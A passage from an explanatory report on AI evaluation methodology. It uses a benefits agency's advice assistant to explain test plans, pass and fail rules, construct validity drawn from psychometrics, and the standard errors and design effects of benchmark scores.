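| Repeats | Five attempts at each question. The first counts towards the score, and the others show how much the answers vary | Mistaking a lucky attempt for a dependable ability |
| Tuning data | 20 other case files for improving the instructions. The developers never see the 80 test files | Settings that work only on the test questions |
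| Logs | All inputs, outputs and grader verdicts, with the code version, for as long as the assistant is in service | Results that nobody can check or reproduce |
| Registration | A dated copy of the plan, lodged with the agency's auditors before the first run | An analysis chosen after seeing the results |
| Deviations | For each change: the date, the reason, whether anyone had seen scores, and the result with and without it | Unreported changes that favour the system |
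| Decision rule | Definitions of pass, fail and inconclusive, with the action that follows each | Treating chance as proof |
| Expiry | A new test after any change to the model, the instructions or the benefit rules | Applying an old result to a new system |

When the agency samples files at random, it can make each file's chance of selection proportional to the number of questions in it. If every file had the same chance, a question in a file of 50 would be only a tenth as likely to enter the test as a question in a file of five. Long cases, which are probably the complicated ones, would then count for too little. With proportional selection, a file containing m of the M questions in the population has a chance of about 80 × m/M of being selected. Each question in a selected file then has a 5/m chance of entering the test, so its overall chance is about 400/M, the same for every question.

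Requiring files to have at least five questions excludes people who asked only one or two. Their questions may be easier, but the agency doesn't know whether they are, so it must either leave these people out of its claim or sample them separately.

Taking five questions from each file saves money, because a specialist has to read the whole file before writing a single answer for the key. But the assistant's five answers are likely to be right or wrong together. If the assistant misreads a date of birth, it may get every question about that claimant wrong. So 400 questions about 80 claimants provide less evidence than 400 questions about 400 claimants.

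For the same reason, the agency has to put all the questions about a given file in either the tuning data or the test data. If two questions about a claimant were in the tuning data and three in the test, the developers could adjust the assistant to that claimant's circumstances without seeing the test questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Of the agency's 400 questions, this would leave only 80 to 120 for the final score. The Network adds that the number of items in the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, so the agency can reasonably keep all 400 for the test and draw a smaller tuning set separately.

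The human check on the grader is also worth doing. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the alliance's trial evaluation of housing recommendations, in which automated scoring missed invented information and faulty prompt templates. Staff found both by reading the raw data. The alliance also warned that a provider may withdraw the model that does the grading, which would break the evaluation. The agency should therefore name a replacement grader in the plan and check it against the specialists in the same way.

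How the agency counts repeated attempts can change the score a lot. Suppose an assistant had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If the agency counted a question as correct whenever at least one of five attempts succeeded, the expected score would be 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). That might be sensible for a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep one that works. But a claimant gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right, so the agency counts only the first attempt.

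### Registering the plan and recording changes

Under the Network's definition of preregistration, evaluators approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. The agency can draft its report with the figures left blank and a conclusion for each possible outcome. Writing these conclusions can help managers find out before the test whether they disagree about what to do after a score of 91%.

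The agency can still correct mistakes after it registers a plan. Suppose a specialist notices after the test that part of the answer key relies on a rule that changed in April. The agency should fix the key, and staff need to recheck the answers marked right as well as the 32 marked wrong. If they recheck only the wrong ones, their corrections can only raise the score. They also need to report the score before and after the correction.

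The deviation record includes whether anyone had seen a score before a change was made, because changes made before then are less worrying. The Network similarly asks evaluators who adjust a protocol to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Without such a record, a reader cannot tell whether a change was a single necessary correction or the last of twenty attempts to reach 90%.

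### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The assistant scored 92% on the sample, but the requirement concerns the whole population of questions. A system that is right slightly less than 90% of the time could score 92% by chance. The agency could adopt the following rule:

- **Pass:** the result gives at least 95% confidence that accuracy across the population is 90% or more. The assistant may answer without a caseworker checking.
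- **Fail:** the score is below 90%. The assistant goes back to its developers.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result. Caseworkers check every answer while the agency tests one further sample, of a size set in the plan.

If all 400 answers were independent, a pass would require at least 371 correct. Because the questions come in groups of five, the actual pass mark should be somewhat higher. The assistant's score of 368 is inconclusive with either pass mark.

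The limit of one further sample matters because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. An assistant that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of reaching 371 in a single test. If the agency kept drawing new samples and stopped at the first pass, that chance would rise to about 30% over ten tests. Even one extra sample gives the assistant a second chance, so the pass mark for the combined results should allow for that.

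The rule demands strong evidence for a pass but very little for a fail, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let W be the cost of wrongly passing an assistant that does not meet the requirement, and F the cost of wrongly failing one that does. Let p be the probability, given the test result, that the assistant meets the requirement. Launching it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding it back has an expected cost of p × F. Launching is therefore the better choice when

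p > W / (W + F).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agency should launch whenever the assistant is more likely than not to meet the requirement. If a wrong launch is 19 times as bad as the other mistake, p, the probability that the assistant meets the requirement, must exceed 95%.

For 368 correct answers out of 400, p is about 90%, assuming that the answers are independent and that every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand. An agency that considers a wrong launch four times as bad as a wrong rejection needs p to be at least 80%, so it would launch, while one that considers it 19 times as bad needs 95% and would not. Both have the same evidence, and further statistical analysis can't settle which of them has weighed the two errors correctly. The people responsible for the service have to make that judgment, and they should make it before the test, when they don't yet know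 which judgment would lead to the decision they want.

A stricter rule can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Under the 371-answer rule, an assistant whose true accuracy is 92% would pass only about one test in three. If claimants currently wait weeks for an adviser, or if advisers are right only 85% of the time, holding back such an assistant leaves claimants worse off. The Network recommends comparing AI with a human baseline where that suits the purpose of the test. Here the baseline would help the agency estimate F.

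The percentage of correct answers also counts all mistakes equally. A claimant wrongly told that they are not entitled may never apply, whereas one wrongly told that they are entitled will probably apply and be turned down. An assistant whose 32 errors were all of the first kind would do much more harm than one whose errors were all of the second, yet both would score 92%. The Network gives a similar example from recruitment, where an employer may care more about missing strong candidates than about letting weak ones through, or the reverse. The agency should count the two kinds of error separately, and could set a stricter limit for the first.

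The cost of a wrong launch also depends on how the agency uses the assistant. In their comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers observe that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that helps a person but inadequate for one that works alone. A caseworker who reads each answer may catch many errors, which makes W smaller. The agency could therefore reasonably set a higher pass mark for unsupervised use than for supervised use.

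### Comments on the drafts

The fair housing alliance sent its letter on AI 800-2 with 17 other civil-rights and civil-society organisations. After trying the draft guidance on its housing example, the alliance concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when an evaluator defines what to measure and why. An evaluation can follow every later step correctly and still miss discrimination if the objectives don't include it.

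The organisations asked NIST to add tests for disparate treatment, in which a system gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic, and for disparate impact, in which outcomes differ between groups. They wanted stricter standards for high-stakes uses, with results for each group, human review and monitoring after launch. They also asked for recommended courses of action when an evaluation finds a system harmful or unfit for its purpose, which military test plans have long covered.

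The benefits assistant shows why results for each group matter. Suppose eight of the 80 case files belong to disabled claimants. The assistant could get 20 of the 40 questions about those files wrong and still score 92% overall if it answered 348 of the other 360 correctly. The plan in the table would not reveal this. Reporting a separate score for disabled claimants would help, but eight files are too few for a precise figure, so the agency should draw extra files from the groups it is most concerned about.

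Industry comments on the benchmark draft are harder to find, but TechNet (2025), an American association of technology executives, responded to NIST's earlier outline for a TEVV standard. It welcomed NIST's decision to help organisations design their own tests instead of prescribing methods. It also wanted NIST to make adversarial testing a core step for high-risk systems, publish a library of standard metrics, and add a severity scale for flaws, like those used in cybersecurity. Like the civil-rights groups, TechNet asked for monitoring after launch and complained that simple accuracy leaves out too much. The main difference is that the civil-rights groups want certain tests to be mandatory in high-stakes fields, while TechNet wants organisations to choose from a list. Because its guidance is voluntary, NIST could recommend those tests but not require them.

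A more general objection is that test plans turn into box-ticking. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, writes that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure may stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If a supplier knows that an agency will buy any assistant that scores 90% on a benchmark, the supplier has a reason to raise the score whether or not the assistant's advice improves.

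NIST discusses Goodhart's law in the TEVV-Athlon draft. According to Marks, NIST addresses it by avoiding a standard list of tests, combining several kinds of evaluation and including real-world testing. Marks sees this flexibility as part of the framework's value but expects pressure to standardise it, because auditors want evidence and executives want results they can understand. He suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test.

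Flexibility solves only part of the problem, because an organisation that sets its own objectives can set easy ones. TechNet's library of metrics would make easy objectives harder to hide, but it would also give suppliers fixed targets to optimise for. Independent review of the plan before testing seems more promising. The agency's auditors could ask which realistic result would stop the launch, and reject the plan if no such result exists.

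## How can one show that a test measures what it names?

A test plan can fix the sample, the grader and the pass mark in advance and still measure the wrong thing. The plan for the benefits assistant names its construct as determining entitlement from a case file and the current rules, but an assistant might score well by recognising common types of case and repeating the usual answer. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one, but nobody has a reference instrument for legal reasoning or harmlessness, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence. Psychologists developed methods for gathering such evidence for tests of people, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them.

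### Validity in psychology

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome that people can observe directly and care about for its own sake. An employer who has no interest in how well workers manipulate blocks may still use a block test if the scores predict good work. The tester can also define the full range of relevant questions and draw a sample from it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "construct validation" for the work required in the harder case, where no criterion or range of questions fully defines the quality of interest.

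Their example is an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs little more than this figure. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition ought to be related to class and career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

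Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect constructs to each other and to observations. The tester derives predictions from the network and checks them. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and the result alone does not show which. People also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist limits "aggressiveness" to open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not.

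Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state a degree of validity rather than declare a test valid. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range that more studies could narrow.

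Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that evidence about content, criteria and consequences all belongs to construct validity. In this unified view, validity is a judgement about what scores mean and what people may do with them, and the same test can support one interpretation and not another. Messick named two main threats:

- **Construct underrepresentation:** the test is too narrow. The same-month test of late payments is an extreme case, since it leaves out every payment that crosses into another month.
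- **Construct-irrelevant variance:** something else affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a system knows the answer but fails to produce the required format, or too easy, as when the longest option is usually the right one.

Whether an influence on test scores is irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics may distort scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader construct that includes communication.

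Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the unified view combines two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what the tester says and whether a particular use of it is justified. Separating them suits the agency's plan, which relies on benefits specialists for the answer key but leaves the decision about use to the head of the advice service.

The psychometrician Michael Kane treats validation as an argument from score to claim. The evaluator first states every inference that the intended use relies on, then examines the evidence for each. Applied to the assistant's 92%, Kane's four types of inference are:

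1. **Scoring:** the 368 answers that the grader accepted really are correct.
2. **Generalisation:** the assistant would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation:** its performance on test questions carries over to the live service.
4. **Decision:** accuracy at this level justifies letting it answer unsupervised.

The whole argument fails if any one of these fails, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on the most doubtful one. For example, using ten times as many questions would strengthen the generalisation but would not fix a faulty answer key.

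### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence an evaluator needs to support it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An evaluator could claim that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim needs much more support, because mathematical reasoning is a construct, while accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion that anyone with the textbook can measure.

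They set out five kinds of validity. The table applies them to the benefits assistant.

| Kind | What the evaluator asks | What the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Whether the 400 questions include all the main benefits and family circumstances |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with, or predict, an accepted standard? | Whether officials later overturn less of the advice from higher-scoring versions |
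| Construct | Does the test capture the construct, and only the construct? | Whether scores follow other tests of entitlement more closely than tests of fluent writing |
| External | Do results hold in other settings? | Whether accuracy holds when questions contain spelling mistakes |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Whether the supplier neglects clear explanations because only correctness counts |

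Salaudeen and colleagues consider all five kinds of validity necessary, but some take no extra work to establish for some claims. If the claim is about what the evaluator measured, content and external validity matter most. If it is about a different criterion, the evaluator needs evidence that the measurement predicts that criterion. Only a claim that involves a construct requires full construct validation, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI research still lacks an explicit nomological network to guide this work.

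One example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers have presented GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The scores are much better evidence of accuracy on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, although evaluators should still check whether the questions leave out parts of each subject. An evaluator can therefore often strengthen a weak argument by narrowing the claim, without changing the test.

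### From a concept to a set of questions

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach proposed in 2021 that computer scientists assess claims about constructs using the kinds of validity that social scientists use. They and their co-authors later extended the approach to generative AI. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues distinguish four levels: the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition; the instruments that measure it; and the resulting measurements. Their main example is a measure of how much of the text a system produces demeans social groups.

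To define the concept, the evaluators first choose which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then identify observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Each sign is an indicator, scored by the number of times it occurs in an output, and the measure is the sum of these scores.

To make the concept measurable, someone has to count its signs. This could be sociolinguists, who know the patterns; members of the groups, who have relevant experience; or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. Whoever counts needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to find ambiguities.

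Evaluators choose the test items by defining the population of outputs that the claim covers and deciding how to sample from it. Otherwise, nobody can say what the total score represents.

To check content, the evaluators can ask people with disabilities to review the list of signs. The reviewers might notice that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". To check convergence, the evaluators can compare the human counts with those of a program that looks for the same signs. Since both use the same definition, a large disagreement points to a fault in the counting. To check separation from other constructs, they can compare the scores with a measure of hostile text. The two should be related, but if they are almost identical, the test may only be detecting hostility. To check prediction, they can see whether high scores occur mostly where the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups,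 as earlier knowledge suggests. Predicting what happens in deployment requires evidence from real use.

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people without technical training take part in the argument. A claimants' organisation may have no view on the benefits agency's grading software, but it could well insist that a correct answer must include the application deadline.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a loosely defined concept to a dataset. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts. The scores mix their different answers, and no later statistical analysis can recover a single definition from them.

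The labels that evaluators use to validate their instruments also depend on somebody's definition, so agreement with them does not prove that a test measures what it names. A grader could match the agency's answer key perfectly while marking incomplete advice as correct, if the key contains the same error.

### When the format drives the scores

Convergence and separation are easiest to judge together. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. It treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the scores.

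Suppose the benefits agency has many candidate assistants. It tests each on two skills, determining entitlement and calculating payments, and tests each skill in two formats, multiple choice and written answers. It then correlates the scores across the assistants.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same skill, different formats | 0.35 |
| Different skills, same format | 0.75 |
| Different skills, different formats | 0.25 |

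Campbell and Fiske had four requirements for such a table. First, two tests of the same trait should correlate well above zero, and the agency's 0.35 arguably passes. Second, they should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method, and 0.35 exceeds 0.25. Third, they should correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method. The agency's tests fail this requirement badly, with 0.35 against 0.75. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method the tester uses, which the agency cannot check with only two skills.

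A simple model shows how much the format matters. In this model, each score has a variance of 1 and is the sum of four independent parts: a general part common to all the tests, a part for the skill, a part for the format, and a remainder specific to one test. The correlation between two tests then equals the variance of the parts they share. Tests that differ in both skill and format share only the general part, so its variance is 0.25. Tests of the same skill in different formats also share the skill part, so its variance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Tests of different skills in the same format share the general and format parts, so the variance of the format part is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The remainder has a variance of 0.15.

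Half of the variation in the scores thus comes from the format, and only a tenth from the skill the test names. Random noise could explain at most the remaining 15%, so repeating the tests would not solve the problem. An agency that chose the assistant with the best multiple-choice score on entitlement would mostly be selecting for skill at multiple choice, which does not help claimants who write in with questions. The agency should test assistants in the format its service uses.

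Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other, while ratings and word associations for the same trait correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16. The classmates' ratings therefore probably reflected a general opinion of each child rather than four separate traits.

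### Estimating the ability behind the scores

With scores for many models on many tests, an evaluator can estimate abilities directly. The latent factor model, which psychologists use for this purpose, treats a score as the product of an unobserved ability and the test's sensitivity to it, plus error:

x_ij = λ_j × f_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of model i on test j, f_i is the ability of model i, λ_j is the loading of test j (how strongly its scores respond to the ability), and e_ij is everything else, including quirks of the test. If scores and abilities are standardised and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. With several abilities, there is one such product for each. Two mathematics tests should load on the same ability, and a history test should load on it much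 less.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In a standard version with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. It was the strongest influence on 15 of the 19 groups, and a curve based on language model size (the number of adjustable values) explained about 47% of the factor's variation. Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability was largely a stand-in for size.

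Kearns then made model size an explicit influence on the abilities and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since multiple-choice scores level off near the rate of guessing and near 100%. After these changes, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one. A third, with 14%, resembled the second factor of the standard version, which had accounted for 16%. Kearns associates the three roughly with simple counting and parsing, with common-sense and semantic judgement, and with keeping track of several steps.

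That conclusion overstates the evidence about size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors still rose with size in the full model. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity but made the absolute fit slightly worse.

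Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a group of questions that the model had not seen. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method that does not account for measurement error. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns derived the factors from the data and interpreted them afterwards, which is a less demanding test than specifying them in advance.

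Even so, the study gives evaluators good reason to be cautious, because when nearly all tests correlate with each other, a high correlation between two mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures mathematics. To be stronger evidence, that correlation must be clearly higher than either benchmark's correlation with, say, a geography quiz.

### What authors of benchmarks do in practice

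Few benchmark papers provide evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. Of the 46,114 articles initially considered, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to the final set.

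Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to obtain, and 17% used any random sampling. Only 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results. While 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its intended construct, that figure is generous because a paper could qualify by pointing out that its tasks were realistic. Only 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the minimum needed to show convergence.

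The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, though many developers now rely on them.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist and applied it to GSM8K, a well-known set of school math word problems.

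| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon, its limits and its components | Clear definition, but no separate measure of reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | The authors gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Choose representative items | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
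| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret questions held back |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | A comparison with earlier sets, but little on how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues draw the same distinction for GPQA. A checklist can't settle such questions, because a benchmark can satisfy every item for one claim and fail for another, but it does make benchmark authors write down what they are claiming. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and they ask authors to explain the ones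 they skip.

### Objections to borrowing from psychology

One objection is that theories of human testing may not apply to AI models. Exams for people work partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can recite the rules on housing benefit has usually learned to apply them as well, but a language model might do one without the other. Human exams also omit some tasks that are difficult for models. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so Bean and colleagues warn that success on it would not predict how a model handles large numbers. Kearns discusses an earlier study in which researchers tried to sort the results of 591 models into categories from a theory of human cognition and could not get an acceptable fit.

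These are good reasons not to interpret a model's score on a human exam as one would a person's. Wallach and colleagues agree, and say they want to borrow social scientists' process of measurement, not their existing tests. The objection makes validation more necessary, because the usual links between human abilities may be missing in a model and evaluators have to check for them.

A more practical difficulty is that correlations need many models. The first factor analysis of language models used only 29. With 29 independent cases, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.64, which is compatible with almost no relationship or a strong one. Larger collections help less than their size suggests, because many models are closely related. The analysis of 591 models started with 3,862 and removed the redundant ones. Kearns adds that models hardly form a stable population,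 since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and new models quickly replace them.

Correlation is only one source of evidence. Messick held that no single form of evidence is indispensable, and that where small samples rule one out, testers can rely more on others. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the question, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. They also favoured experiments that change one thing and check whether scores change as the theory predicts.

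The benefits agency can do this with a single assistant. It could take 50 case files and make two altered versions of each, one changing a fact that matters under the rules, such as moving the claimant's age across a threshold, and the other changing a fact that does not, such as the claimant's name. An assistant that determines entitlement should change its answer for the first version and keep it for the second. An assistant that only recognises familiar types of case would probably miss many of the age changes. This experiment tests the agency's construct more directly than a correlation across a thousand models would.

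The last objection is that a deployer may not need a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that people can use olympiad scores to predict accuracy on textbook algebra if the predictions are reliable, even while theorists argue about what the scores measure. The agency is in an even better position, because it draws its test questions from those claimants asked. It can claim that the assistant answers a certain percentage of such questions correctly without claiming anything about its legal reasoning. It still has to define "correct", but it can skip most of the work on convergence and separation.

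This is a sensible way to save effort while the questions stay the same. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that practitioners usually have to make predictions about new situations, for which they have no correlations yet, and need a construct to do so. If the government introduces a new disability benefit, last year's questions don't cover it. The agency's plan calls for a new test after such a change, and the agency could skip it only by showing that the old test measures the assistant's ability to apply rules it has never seen.

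## How much would the score change if the test were run again?

Even when a test measures what it is meant to measure, chance affects the score. The benefits assistant answered 368 of 400 questions correctly. With another 400 questions, or with the same 400 on another day, it might have got 360 or 375 right. The agency wants to draw a conclusion about how well the assistant answers claimants' questions in general, so it needs to know how much the score could vary.

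### What can differ between two runs

| What varies | How the agency could observe it | New questions needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | Draw other case files from the same population | Yes |
| The random choice of words in each answer | Ask the same questions again with the same settings | No |
| The wording of the instructions | Ask the same questions under several sensible wordings | No |
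| The serving configuration, such as the provider, the interface or web search | Ask the same questions through each configuration | No |
| The grader | Have a second grader mark the same answers | No, and no new answers either |

An evaluator can study several of these sources of variation at once. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, repeats each prompt across different interfaces, with and without search, and over several runs. But not every source matters for every claim. The agency's plan fixes the instructions and settings and calls for a new test if the instructions change, so the agency can ignore how other wordings would have affected the score.

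Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes "prediction noise", the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from "data noise", the variation that comes from sampling different questions. The total variance is the sum of the two.

Suppose Assistant A always correctly answers the same 92% of the questions the test could draw from and always gets the rest wrong, while Assistant B has a 92% chance of answering each question correctly. If the agency keeps rerunning the same 400 questions, A's score never changes, while B's typically moves by about a point. If the agency draws 400 new questions each time, the two scores vary equally. So a score that stays the same over ten reruns of the same questions is no evidence that it would hold for other questions. Wang criticises evaluations that use the spread between reruns as their only measure of noise.

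### The standard error of 92%

The agency can estimate the effect of drawing new questions without drawing any, provided that it chose the ones it has at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population and applies the textbook formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on a sample and the true rate. For answers that are either right or wrong, with a proportion p correct out of n, it is

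SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The assistant's standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 89.3% to 94.7%. If the agency repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. The interval includes values below 90%, so the test does not show that the assistant meets the requirement. The agency's rule for a pass concerns only the lower limit, so it uses 1.645 standard errors, but this gives a limit of 89.8%, which is still too low.

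With one attempt at each question, the formula already covers both prediction noise and data noise. Further attempts reduce only the first. If V is the variance between questions in the chance of a right answer, W is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and the agency averages K attempts, the variance of the score is

(V + W/K) / n.

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds.

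Averaging all five attempts in the plan, instead of counting only the first, would give the agency a much more precise estimate of the same rate if the assistant behaves like B, but no gain in precision if it behaves like A. The 2,000 answers would still come from only 400 questions, and treating them as answers to 2,000 separate questions would be a mistake. If 92% of them were correct, that mistake would shrink the interval to between 90.8% and 93.2%, and the assistant would pass because repeated attempts had been counted as new questions.

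Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less, because that changes the system under test. If a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, its expected score is 67%. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets a question right if that chance was above one half and wrong if it was below. The score rises to 75%, and the variance between questions rises about fivefold.

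### Five questions from each case file

The interval of 89.3% to 94.7% assumes 400 independent answers, but answers about the same case file tend to be right or wrong together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of questions per file and ρ is the correlation between answers within a file. The correlation is 0 if answers from the same file are no more alike than answers from different files, and 1 if the assistant always gets either all or none of a file's questions right. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the variance triples, the standard error rises to 2.35 points, and the interval widens to 87.4–96.6%. The 400 questions provide about as much information as 133 independent ones.

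This correlation also raises the pass mark from 371 out of 400, the mark for independent answers, to about 378. An assistant whose true accuracy is 92% would reach that only about one time in six.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. In the mathematics experiment, the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only about half the time.

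Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 3.05 times as large once the calculation accounted for questions that share a passage. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the test itself by checking whether errors cluster in the same groups. This works poorly when there are few groups. Qiu recommends using earlier results on the same benchmark, or a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources. The agency's 20 tuning files would be enough by that standard, but the developers have adjusted the assistant to them, so its errors there may follow a different pattern.

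### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 92%, and the agency wants a statistical power of 80%, that is, an 80% chance of showing that the accuracy exceeds 90%, with at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant that is right exactly 90% of the time. The number of independent questions it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / (0.92 − 0.90)]² ≈ 1,300.

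The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With five questions per file and a correlation of 0.5, the agency has to triple the 1,300 questions to 3,900, drawn from 780 files. It could instead take one question from each of 1,300 files, or two from each of 975. Which is cheapest depends on whether specialists spend more time reading files or writing answers for the key. The International Network advises evaluators to balance power against the cost of more items and trials. Doubling the questions to ten per file in the same 80 files would cut the standard error by only about 4%.

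The distance between the assistant's true accuracy and the threshold matters even more. If the true accuracy were 95%, about 185 independent questions would be enough. Improving the assistant may therefore take less work than proving that it is slightly above the threshold.

### NIST's statistical model

So far the claim has been about claimants' questions in general, but an evaluator may care only about the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in it.

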